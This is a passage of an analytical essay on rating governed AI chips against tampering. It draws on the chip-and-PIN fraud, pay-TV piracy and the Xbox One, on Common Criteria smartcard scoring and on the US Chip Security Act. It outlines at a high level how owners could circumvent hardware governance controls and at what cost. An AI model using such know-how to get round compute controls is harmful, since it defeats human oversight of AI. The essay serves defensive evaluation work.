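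The model describes mass attackers and leaves out those who study a few valuable targets and can afford custom attacks. The owner of a fleet of governed AI chips is closer to the second kind. Companies may take more than six months to patch 90 per cent of their vulnerable machines, and an owner attacking his own chips can delay updates for longer. He therefore has even more reason than a mass attacker to keep using an attack that works.

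The assumption of negligible running costs fits chip A, where attacking each further chip costs $100, but not chip B, where it costs $8,000 (all figures for chips A and B are illustrative). An attacker paying $8,000 per chip may look for a cheaper method while the first one still works, as pay-television pirates did in the 1990s. The finding that attackers settle for one exploit per version therefore applies only to attacks that are cheap to repeat.

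### A laboratory attack becomes a fraud

The best-documented hardware case involves bank cards. In *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues showed that a thief could pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN, by putting a device between the card and the shop's terminal. The prices they gave for the electronics add up to $199, excluding a laptop, and they considered the skills needed elementary. Finding the flaw was harder than building the equipment, because they had to establish 14 facts, three by experiment, about a system whose core specifications ran to 707 pages.

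From the facts available in February 2010, the model would have predicted a small criminal business. Publication had removed most of the fixed cost, leaving mainly the work of making the equipment small enough to hide. Each use required a stolen card, so the marginal cost was well above zero and the fleet was limited to the cards a gang could steal, out of more than 730 million in circulation.

The value per card was the hardest quantity to judge. Critics of the paper argued that a thief would have little time before the owner cancelled the card. Murdoch and colleagues thought the attack would become most attractive once criminals could no longer make payments with copied magnetic strips. In the model, losing their best alternative would raise v. The UK Cards Association, a banking trade body, predicted that the attack would "never present a real threat" to customers' cards.

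In May 2011 a French banking group noticed that a dozen cards stolen in France were being used in Belgium. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015), in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, examined one of about 40 forgeries for the criminal investigation. The forgers had fitted the equivalent of the Cambridge equipment inside a payment card. Ferradi's slides on the case put the net loss at less than €600,000, over 7,000 transactions. The inputs that Witteman invented for this kind of attack look quite different:

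| | Witteman's example | French fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 100 | 40 |
| Value taken per card | €500 | up to €15,000 |
| Total taken | €50,000 | under €600,000 |
| Fixed cost | €30,000 | unknown |
| Marginal cost per card | €100 | unknown, but included two stolen cards |
| Profit | €10,000 | unknown |

The gang resold the goods it bought, so it earned less than the banks lost. If it received 30 per cent of their value (an assumption), each card brought in up to €4,500. With Witteman's costs, the gang would have broken even on its seventh card and made a profit of about €146,000. On the same assumptions, the research could have cost up to €176,000 before the gang lost money. The gang may have been willing to spend more, since it presumably did not plan to stop at 40 cards.

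The model correctly predicted that a small gang could profit from the attack, but an estimate of v based on the published attack would have been far too low. *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?*, a Bentham's Gaze post by one of the Cambridge researchers, explains that the forgers had added a feature that kept terminals from checking with the bank, so a card went on working after its owner had reported it stolen. The Cambridge team had not considered this. Attackers can therefore spend research money on raising v as well as on lowering c. Someone attacking a governed AI chip could also raise v by hiding the tampering from inspectors in order to use the chip for longer.

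The fraud also gives a rough idea of how much risk of exposure an attacker can tolerate. According to SecurityWeek, investigators found a member of the gang by comparing the times and places of the payments with records of SIM cards near the shops. Finextra's *Researchers reveal chip and PIN hack* reports five arrests in 2011 and 2012. If being stopped after 40 cards was typical, the chance of exposure was about 1 in 40 per card. At that rate, an attacker could expect to break only about 40 chips before being exposed, but would need to break 2,021 of chip A or 2,500 of chip B to break even. The card gang could still profit at that rate because it needed only a few cards to recover its costs.

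Nobody knows whether the gang copied the Cambridge attack. Fifteen months passed between the paper and the discovery of the fraud, which was long enough to develop the forgeries. But the forgeries were more sophisticated than the researchers' equipment, and according to Bentham's Gaze, the gang may have invented the method independently. The case therefore cannot confirm that attackers wait for others to publish.

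### Devices whose owners want them broken

Pay-television cards are the standard example of a high fixed cost, a tiny marginal cost and a large fleet. The model predicts that pirates will pay for expensive research, and will pay again when the operator replaces the cards. With the inputs Witteman invented for card sharing, even €1 million of research would pay for itself after 11,112 customers. Anderson's history fits the prediction: he describes a "long war" in which pirates cloned subscriber cards and the industry improved them. We don't have the pirates' budgets or sales figures, so we can confirm the direction of the prediction but not the numbers.

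Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk by one of the Xbox One's security designers, reported that nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating in the nearly six years since its 2013 launch. It had seemed likely to be cracked too, because, as Chen noted, people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. The market was also large enough to fund a serious attempt. A pirate who sold 400,000 unlocking devices at a margin of $30 (illustrative figures) could have spent $12 million on research before losing money.

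Chen faced the same problem as the designer of a governed AI chip. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), PC security protects the owner against outsiders, whereas a console is like a shelter built on hostile territory. The Xbox One's designers assumed that an attacker could alter anything the processor read from storage or even main memory. Intel and AMD, by contrast, put the memory-bus attacks of 2025 outside their threat models. The abstract of Chen's talk gives no target cost for a physical attack, so the result cannot be compared with one.

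The Xbox One resisted attack for about twelve years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack at the RE//verse conference in 2026. It targets the first code the console runs at startup, which is built into the silicon and cannot be updated. An account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) calls the result a complete compromise. The attack affects early versions of the hardware.

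Semiconductor Engineering gives the number of attempts but no budget or working hours. Finding reliable settings took millions of runs, after which about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. Assuming one second per attempt, each million runs would take about twelve days, and a success just under three hours on average. The equipment could do this unattended, so most of the fixed cost was probably skilled labour. A $12 million budget would have paid for a lot of it. Unless the work was much harder in 2014 than in 2026, a high fixed cost alone probably doesn't explain why pirates stayed away.

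A low margin is one alternative, since few customers would have paid if each console needed its own tuning or if the attack had to succeed again each time the console was switched on. Microsoft had also limited what most breaks were worth. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, explains that the console's software was protected in separate layers with changing keys. Breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones, so v lasted only until the next update. The code that Gaasedelen attacked was the only critical part without this added protection.

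Microsoft may also have removed a motive for attacking the console by letting owners register as developers and run their own software on it. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer calling this an intentional deterrent. That is weak evidence of Microsoft's intent, but the reasoning is plausible. Hobbyists who want to run home-made programs may do the expensive research for free, and pirates can then use it. If hobbyists can already run their programs, pirates have to pay F themselves. The nearest equivalent for governed AI chips would be easy permission for harmless work that the restrictions happen to block.

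The profit test would not have predicted an attack in 2026, when the console was twelve years old and few people would have paid to unlock it. Gaasedelen's abstract presents the console's reputation as a challenge, which suggests he had motives other than profit. The model can still predict how widely others will use the attack. The attack works only on early consoles, and each would presumably need extra hardware, so any business based on it should be small. The Hacker News commenters also doubted that anyone would turn it into a product. A large trade in unlocking devices would be evidence against the model.

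### Published attacks with no known use at scale

The weakness behind the chip-and-PIN fraud was partly known long before 2010. Murdoch and colleagues cite a 1999 paper which noted that nothing authenticated the command for checking the PIN. Some who responded to their work claimed that the card companies had known of the attack since 2002. There is no confirmed criminal use of the attack before 2011.

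The model can explain the delay in two ways. Before 2010 a criminal would have had to do the research himself, and copying magnetic strips was an easier way to steal. Total British losses from card, cheque and online-banking fraud fell from £563 million in 2004 to £491 million in 2006, while chip and PIN was being introduced, but rose to £704 million by 2008. Murdoch and colleagues concluded that criminals had mostly moved to other kinds of fraud. Attackers with good alternatives have a low v, even when a system has a serious flaw.

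The flaw also stayed open in Britain after the French case. The forensic researchers developed and deployed two countermeasures within a week, and Softpedia's *X-Ray scans were needed to detect the forged credit cards* quotes them as saying that the attack they described no longer worked. But Bentham's Gaze reported in 2015 that the Cambridge team's demonstrations still worked in Britain. British banks checked almost every transaction online, so the feature that had kept the French gang's cards working would have failed there. A difference in v could therefore explain why the same flaw led to a known fraud in one place and not in the other.

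Criminals also appear not to have made large-scale use of Tarnovsky's break of the Infineon chip or the memory-bus attacks of 2025. For the Infineon chip, this fits a marginal cost of six or seven hours of laboratory work. The memory-bus attacks are cheap to repeat, so their apparent lack of use fits the model only if criminals gain little from them or have difficulty getting into a data centre, and neither would deter an owner from attacking his own servers.

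Research on attacks against circuit boards has a similar shortage of cases. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor found in *SoK* that papers proposing new defences often justify them with the same few examples: a Bloomberg report called "The Big Hack", modification chips for games consoles, and the interception of computer equipment during delivery. These are too few to estimate how often such attacks happen.

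### What the record leaves out

Failed attempts, such as those on the IBM 4758's hardware, rarely become public. Suppose ten teams each spend $1 million on comparable chips and four succeed. The published accounts of those four attacks will show a cost of $1 million each, although the ten teams together spent $2.5 million per success. An evaluator who takes F from the published accounts will expect attackers to break even on far fewer chips than they need.

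Successful attacks that stay secret distort the record in the other direction. Bank customers regularly told the Cambridge researchers that thieves had used their stolen cards with the correct PIN, although the customers had never disclosed it. The new attack could explain some of these cases, but banks commonly kept transaction logs for only 120 days and seldom released the data that would have shown whether it did. According to Bentham's Gaze, banks reportedly began looking for traces of the attack only after they learned of the research, so the fraud may have surfaced in 2011 because they had started looking for it.

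States have even less reason to report what they do. A state that broke accelerators in its own data centre would leave no victim to complain and no transactions for a bank to notice. Symantec's records could not include such an attack either, because they contain only what its products detected on customers' computers.

Many people who break hardware also have motives that the profit formula omits. Anderson mentions academics who do it for glory and specialists whom lawyers hire to look for patent infringements. The date of the first public break is therefore weak evidence of when the attack would have become profitable.

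Even for successful attacks, we usually have to reconstruct F. We know the price of the Cambridge team's electronics but not the cost of the team's months of work, and we know neither figure for the French gang.

### Which predictions survive

The best-supported prediction is that attackers reuse methods that already work, at least when repeating them is cheap. The French fraud and pay-television piracy also support the prediction that people will attack when they can recover the cost of the research from a realistic number of targets. Neither case tests the break-even formula, because nobody recorded both the fixed and the marginal cost.

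The opposite prediction, that attackers leave a chip alone when c exceeds v or the fleet is too small, is hard to test against historical records. If nobody reports an attack, the chip may have been too expensive to break, nobody may have tried, or somebody may have succeeded and kept quiet. The Xbox One's twelve-year record does not show which of its defences mattered, and it would look much the same if pirates' lack of interest had been the console's main protection.

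The Xbox One is evidence against using the profit test to predict when someone will first break a chip. An evaluator should forecast the first demonstration separately from the first large-scale use, because the demonstration may depend on how much a design interests researchers, whereas large-scale use depends more on the margin, v − c.

None of these cases involves an attacker who broke thousands of AI accelerators, so the model's predictions for governed chips remain untested. A manufacturer could begin to test them by publishing its estimates of F, c and v before a chip goes on sale. It would then have to pay several teams to attack the chip, and record how many hours each team spent, including the teams that failed.

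## Carrying the estimates into a rating for governed AI chips

A regulator or treaty partner who has to accept or reject a chip will probably want the cost estimates reduced to a rating. The simplest rating would be a single figure for the cost of breaking the design, but that figure depends on how many chips the attacker wants. For the invented chips A and B, the cost lines give these totals:

| Chips broken (illustrative) | Chip A | Chip B | More expensive to break |
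|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0m | $5.0m | A, about 4 times |
| 100 | $20.0m | $5.8m | A, about 3.5 times |
| 10,000 | $21m | $85m | B, about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | $120m | $8,005m | B, about 67 times |

A ranks first if the rating is based on one sample, but B ranks first if it is based on the fleet. The last row is plausible for an attacker that is a country, since three Chinese companies alone ordered more than 3 million units of one export-compliant graphics card. A buyer who relied on the one-sample ranking would choose A, which is 67 times cheaper to break at that scale.

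### How Common Criteria evaluations score an attack

Smartcard evaluators already use a rating whose parts resemble fixed and marginal attacker costs. The rating, called attack potential, is a points score for the effort an attack needs. It is part of Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories test security products and certification bodies approve the results. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the European rules for smartcards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The points below come from the February 2025 text, which ENISA released before its formal adoption. The web page for ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists a final version 2, dated 16 December 2025,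 as the applicable one.

The evaluator divides an attack into identification and exploitation, the phases to which Witteman tied his fixed and variable costs. Identification ends with a script for the attack, and the evaluator assumes that a second attacker follows this script during exploitation. The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two phases. The smartcard community added the distinction because people who rely on certificates need to know what an attack costs once somebody has published a script online.

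Each phase earns points for several factors:

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
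| Samples needed | under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples | not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Open samples are special copies on which the evaluator can run test programs or switch off some defences. Equipment grades depend mainly on purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. The evaluator can award the "over four months" points only if measurements justify extrapolating to an attack that long.

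The evaluator then adds the points from both phases. A total of 0 to 15 earns no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. The rating describes the attackers the product can resist. If any factor makes an attack "not practical", the product counts as High against that attack.

### Two attacks with the same score

Attacks with very different cost lines can get the same total. Suppose the attacks on chips A and B have the profiles below, which are invented to fit the attacks' illustrative costs. Neither attack needs open samples.

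| Factor (illustrative) | A, identification | A, exploitation | B, identification | B, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over a month: 5 | under an hour: 0 | over a month: 5 | under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | several fields: 7 | proficient: 2 | expert: 5 | expert: 4 |
| Knowledge | critical: 6 | none: 0 | public: 0 | none: 0 |
| Samples | under 100: 2 | under 10: 0 | under 30: 1 | under 10: 0 |
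| Equipment | bespoke: 5 | standard: 2 | bespoke: 5 | bespoke: 6 |
| **Subtotal** | **25** | **4** | **16** | **13** |

Both attacks total 29 points, so both chips are rated Moderate, although breaking 10,000 chips costs $21 million for A and $85 million for B. The subtotals show this difference, and publishing them beside the rating would be an easy improvement because evaluators already have to document the two phases separately.

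The points do not measure money. ENISA gives no conversion into euros and warns that even the prices in its equipment table are purchase prices, not the cost of an attack. The points also stop rising early as costs increase. Estimates of chip B's fixed cost range from $1.16 million to $18.7 million, but only the number of samples moves to a different level between the low and high estimates, from 6 chips to 60. The sixteenfold increase in cost therefore adds two points, raising the total from 28 to 30, and the chip stays in the Moderate band.

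Ruined chips also have little effect on the score. At a survival rate of 90 per cent, chip B costs the attacker $8,000 per working chip. At 20 per cent the cost would be $158,500, because he would destroy four accelerators for each one he unlocked. He would still need fewer than ten samples per success, so the exploitation score would not change. Leaving out these losses is reasonable for smartcards that cost pennies, but when each accelerator costs $35,000, they may be the designer's best protection.

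The scheme can also count the same machine twice. ENISA assumes a different attacker carries out the exploitation phase, so it awards equipment points again. An owner who attacks his own fleet would carry out both phases and buy the ion-beam machine only once.

Fleet size does not enter the sum. The number of products built, n, appears only in the limit beyond which an attack needs too many samples to be practical. For identification, the limit is 2,000 samples or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, it is 500 or n/(1 + (log n)³), again whichever is lower. With 10,000 chips built, those limits are 588 and 153. They apply to the chips needed for one successful attack, so the score is the same whether the attacker wants to unlock one chip or all 10,000.

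ENISA allows for class breaks by giving exploitation no points if the identification phase reveals a master key that every copy shares. But a class break can still reach the highest band, High, if it is hard enough to find. For example, an attack that takes over a month and requires experts in several fields, information known to only a few individuals, more than 100 samples and several bespoke machines scores 31 on identification alone, which is enough for that band.

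### Grading the attacker

Other schemes grade protection by the kind of attacker it has to withstand. A 2024 report on protecting AI model weights by RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A thief has to steal a model's weights only once, so the categories do not need to specify a number of targets. A rating for governed AI chips that used these categories would have to add that number.

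*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which differ in how far the attacker will go and whether he minds being caught. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves lasting traces, a relatively feasible next step, and thinks they could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Tamper-evidence raises the chance of exposure but may not change the attacker's fixed and marginal costs. It can deter an owner who wants to keep his treaty partners' trust, but not one who has already decided to break the treaty openly.

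In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari links each of three tiers of attacker to a method. Tier 1 is companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting, which he expects mostly to alter firmware or disguise their workloads. Tier 2 is well-funded private groups in permissive countries, which can carry out selected physical attacks with commercially available tools. Tier 3 is states with laboratories that can edit circuits and reverse-engineer whole chips.

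The link between attacker and method is doubtful for a company with a large fleet. On the illustrative figures, a company could make $15 million by attacking 10,000 units of chip B with an ion beam, and it could rent the machines and hire the specialists. It would be in Tier 1 by motive but would use a Tier 3 method. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the tiers to describe only budgets and attitudes to risk, and using the cost lines to work out which method an attacker would choose.

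### What the law requires

No law or technical standard yet appears to set a measurable level of tamper resistance for AI chips. ENISA's bands are measurable, but they apply to smartcards and similar devices. CNAS recommends tying export licences to a chip's security features but doesn't say how strong those features must be. Ansari's test, that circumvention should cost more than compliance, could be measured but has no figure. Petrie's design target for embedded off-switches comes closest, and works out at $100,000 or more per chip. However, it is one researcher's goal, and he gives no test that a finished chip would have to pass.

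The most relevant legislation is the American Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism to verify that nobody has diverted them to a prohibited country.

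Huizenga's text accepts several mechanisms that do not depend on tamper-resistant hardware, including on-site inventories, periodic declarations by trusted American companies, and location checks that run in software or firmware. The Secretary can approve others if they show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted, but the text does not define that confidence as a probability or a cost. The text explicitly does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip.

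The Act comes closest to a cost rating in a later assessment. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years, the Secretary would have to assess stronger methods of preventing tampering and estimate the "expected costs to implement at-scale methods to tamper with" the chips or otherwise get around the protection. That estimate would give the height of the cost line at a large number of chips, but Huizenga doesn't specify how many chips count as "at-scale" or how high the cost would have to be. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the first estimate would be due by the end of 2028. The Secretary could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of completing the assessment.

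In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and the final wording could differ from the June text. The same week, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that tracks its chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that this could meet some of the lawmakers' concerns. Neither article mentions a required level of resistance to owners tampering with the tracking.

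### A procedure for rating a chip

An evaluator could turn the estimates into a rating as follows:

1. Name the governance goal and the number of chips that would defeat it. For a ban on unlicensed training of large models, the number might be 10,000. If one stolen signing key would discredit every report from the fleet, it is 1. The authority should choose the number, because a manufacturer has a reason to choose one that suits its design.
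2. List the attack paths, including those that leave the silicon alone, such as firmware flaws, forged attestations, stolen licensing keys and a backdoor added in the factory.
3. For each path, give a low, a middle and a high estimate of F, of c and of the time the whole job would take.
4. Take the path with the lowest total cost at the chosen number of chips.
5. Compare that cost with the budgets of the attackers the authority is worried about, and with the value of the broken chips for those who want a profit.
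6. State how confident the estimates are and when the rating expires.
7. Rate the chip again if someone publishes an attack, a better tool appears or a key leaks.

The time estimate matters because an attack that takes too long may be useless. In ENISA's smartcard example, a week-long attack is not practical if the card holds only its own keys and the issuer cancels them within days of the card's loss, but an attack may be worth a year's work if the card holds keys for the whole system. ENISA's general guide for the time limit is three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards. For governed AI chips, the limit might be the date by which a treaty partner expects to detect a violation, or the date by which the chips will be obsolete.

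The procedure might work as follows for a goal that 10,000 unlocked chips would defeat. The ranges for chip B come from earlier estimates of its research cost and survival rates of 99, 90 and 80 per cent. The low and high figures for chip A are new, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Low / middle / high (illustrative) | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $8m / $20m / $60m | $1.16m / $5m / $18.7m |
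| Marginal cost | $50 / $100 / $500 | $4,091 / $8,000 / $13,375 |
| Cost of 10,000 chips | $8.5m / $21m / $65m | $42m / $85m / $152m |
| Time, including the search | about 2 years | about 3 years |
| Attacker with $10m | probably too little | too little |
| Attacker with $100m | enough | probably enough |
| Attacker with $1bn | enough | enough |

The published rating for chip B might then read: "Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost between $42 million and $152 million, most likely about $85 million, and take about three years. We have moderate confidence in the cost per chip and low confidence that the list of attacks is complete. This rating is valid for two years." Buyers can compare these figures with their own view of the attackers, which they could not do with a one-word rating such as "Moderate".

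#### When to rate again

How soon a rating goes out of date depends on whether the protection comes from the fixed cost or the marginal cost. If someone published a full attack with ready-made tools, and reproducing it cost $200,000, the cost of breaking 10,000 chips would fall from $21 million to $1.2 million for chip A, but only from $85 million to $80.2 million for chip B. A new tool that halved the cost of ion-beam treatment per chip would reduce the total for chip B to about $64 million. It would not change the total for chip A, because that attack does not use an ion beam on each chip.

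A rating that rests mainly on F should have an early expiry date, since one publication can invalidate it. A rating that rests on c can last longer if the evaluator monitors laboratory tools. If the authority's licensing key leaked, the cost of unlocking either chip would fall almost to nothing, and the authority should withdraw the rating at once.

Similarly, the smartcard scheme awards points for developing a new type of attack only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as established and no longer count the time and expertise that went into inventing it. ENISA also expects to revise its tables from time to time, because computers get faster and tools get cheaper and easier to find.

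### What a laboratory test can establish

A successful test attack, like a claimed reward, gives an upper bound on the cost of breaking one chip. To turn this into a bound for a fleet, the laboratory has to repeat the attack on a batch of chips, because one success is weak evidence of how many would survive. If it treated ten chips and all ten survived, the true survival rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It would have to treat about 30 without a loss to show with the same confidence that at least 90 per cent survive, which is the rate assumed for chip B.

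ENISA notes that smartcard evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without fully carrying it out. They may also stop once they have recovered part of a key and calculate how long the rest would take. Their upper bounds are therefore partly estimates.

An attacker may not be able to get the open samples that evaluators use. ENISA's evaluators therefore score the attack once as they performed it, with extra points for the open samples, and once as an attacker would have to perform it without them. They normally use the lower score. An evaluator of governed AI chips could likewise estimate both costs in dollars and normally use the lower one.

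A failed test gives no firm lower bound. ENISA expects the practical testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. The middle estimate for chip B assumed nine specialist-years of searching. If the chance of success is the same in every week of work, and the search takes M specialist-years on average, the chance that a test of length t finds nothing is

chance of failure = e^(−t/M)

With M at nine years, a three-month test fails 97 per cent of the time. If the chip were much weaker, with M at one year, the test would still fail 78 per cent of the time. Failure is likely either way, so a failed test hardly helps to distinguish a strong chip from a weak one.

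A longer test can give stronger evidence. Testers need to search for about three times M to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an attack. To support the claim that finding one takes at least nine specialist-years on average, they would have to search for 27 specialist-years without success. At $300,000 per specialist-year, that would cost $8.1 million, three times the attacker's expected search cost. The result would still hold only for people with the same skills, tools and ideas as the testers, because M is smaller for someone with a better idea.

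CNAS proposed red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to find its flaws, as well as bug bounties and a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of existing AI chips. These programmes can quickly lower an estimate that is too high. They give much weaker evidence that an estimate is high enough, so a report of a failed test should at least record who tried, for how long, and which attack paths they covered.

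### Objections to a cost rating

The dollar figures are rough, since nobody can price an attack that nobody has found, but the buyer usually needs to know only whether the cost is above or below a given budget. Chip B's range of $42 million to $152 million is narrow enough to show that an attacker with $10 million could not afford the attack and one with $1 billion could, but it leaves the answer uncertain for an attacker with $100 million. A points score would be no more precise in that case and would hide the uncertainty.

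Uncertainty about the marginal cost accounts for about $93 million of the $110 million between the lowest and highest totals for chip B. The authority would therefore learn more by paying a laboratory to measure the survival rate than by asking experts to refine their estimates of the research cost.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a detailed rating would show attackers which path is cheapest and save them part of the search. In the smartcard scheme, ENISA publishes only general outlines of attacks, and certification bodies hold the details. Huizenga's text similarly calls for an unclassified report to Congress that may have a classified annex. An authority could publish the total cost for several fleet sizes, with its range and expiry date, and keep the attack paths confidential. A low published total would still reveal that a cheap attack exists.

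Confidentiality works less well between rivals. A state that relies on another country's chips to verify a treaty has little reason to believe a rating whose evidence it cannot see. It could ask its own laboratory to test the chips and compare the results, though each side might hide an attack it hoped to use later.

The smartcard points also reward secrecy, which suits treaties badly. An attack earns up to nine points if it needs information that the developer guards closely, and publishing the design would lose those points. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for their guarantee processor so that outsiders can audit it. If the critical information about chip A became public, its score would drop from 29 to 23, and its band from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic. Part of that drop would reflect a real loss of security, since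 attackers would have less to research. But a treaty partner could also trust the chip more easily, and the score doesn't count that.

The last objection is that manufacturers will design chips to score well. Under the points system, the maker of chip B needs two more points to reach High. It could earn up to four by letting only a few internal teams see documents that the attack relies on, without making any chip harder to treat. Making the attack more likely to ruin the chip would probably earn nothing, although it would protect the fleet far more. ENISA also lets developers challenge the evaluator's calculation before certification, though the certification body decides if the developer and evaluator cannot agree.

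Manufacturers could exploit a cost rating too. If the authority rated chips only at 10,000 units, a manufacturer might leave them open to a cheap single-chip attack that exposes a signing key. It might also defend against the attacks on the evaluator's list and neglect the others. Publishing the cost at several fleet sizes would reveal the first tactic. To discourage the second, the authority could change laboratories between evaluations and pay a bonus for attacks not on the list.
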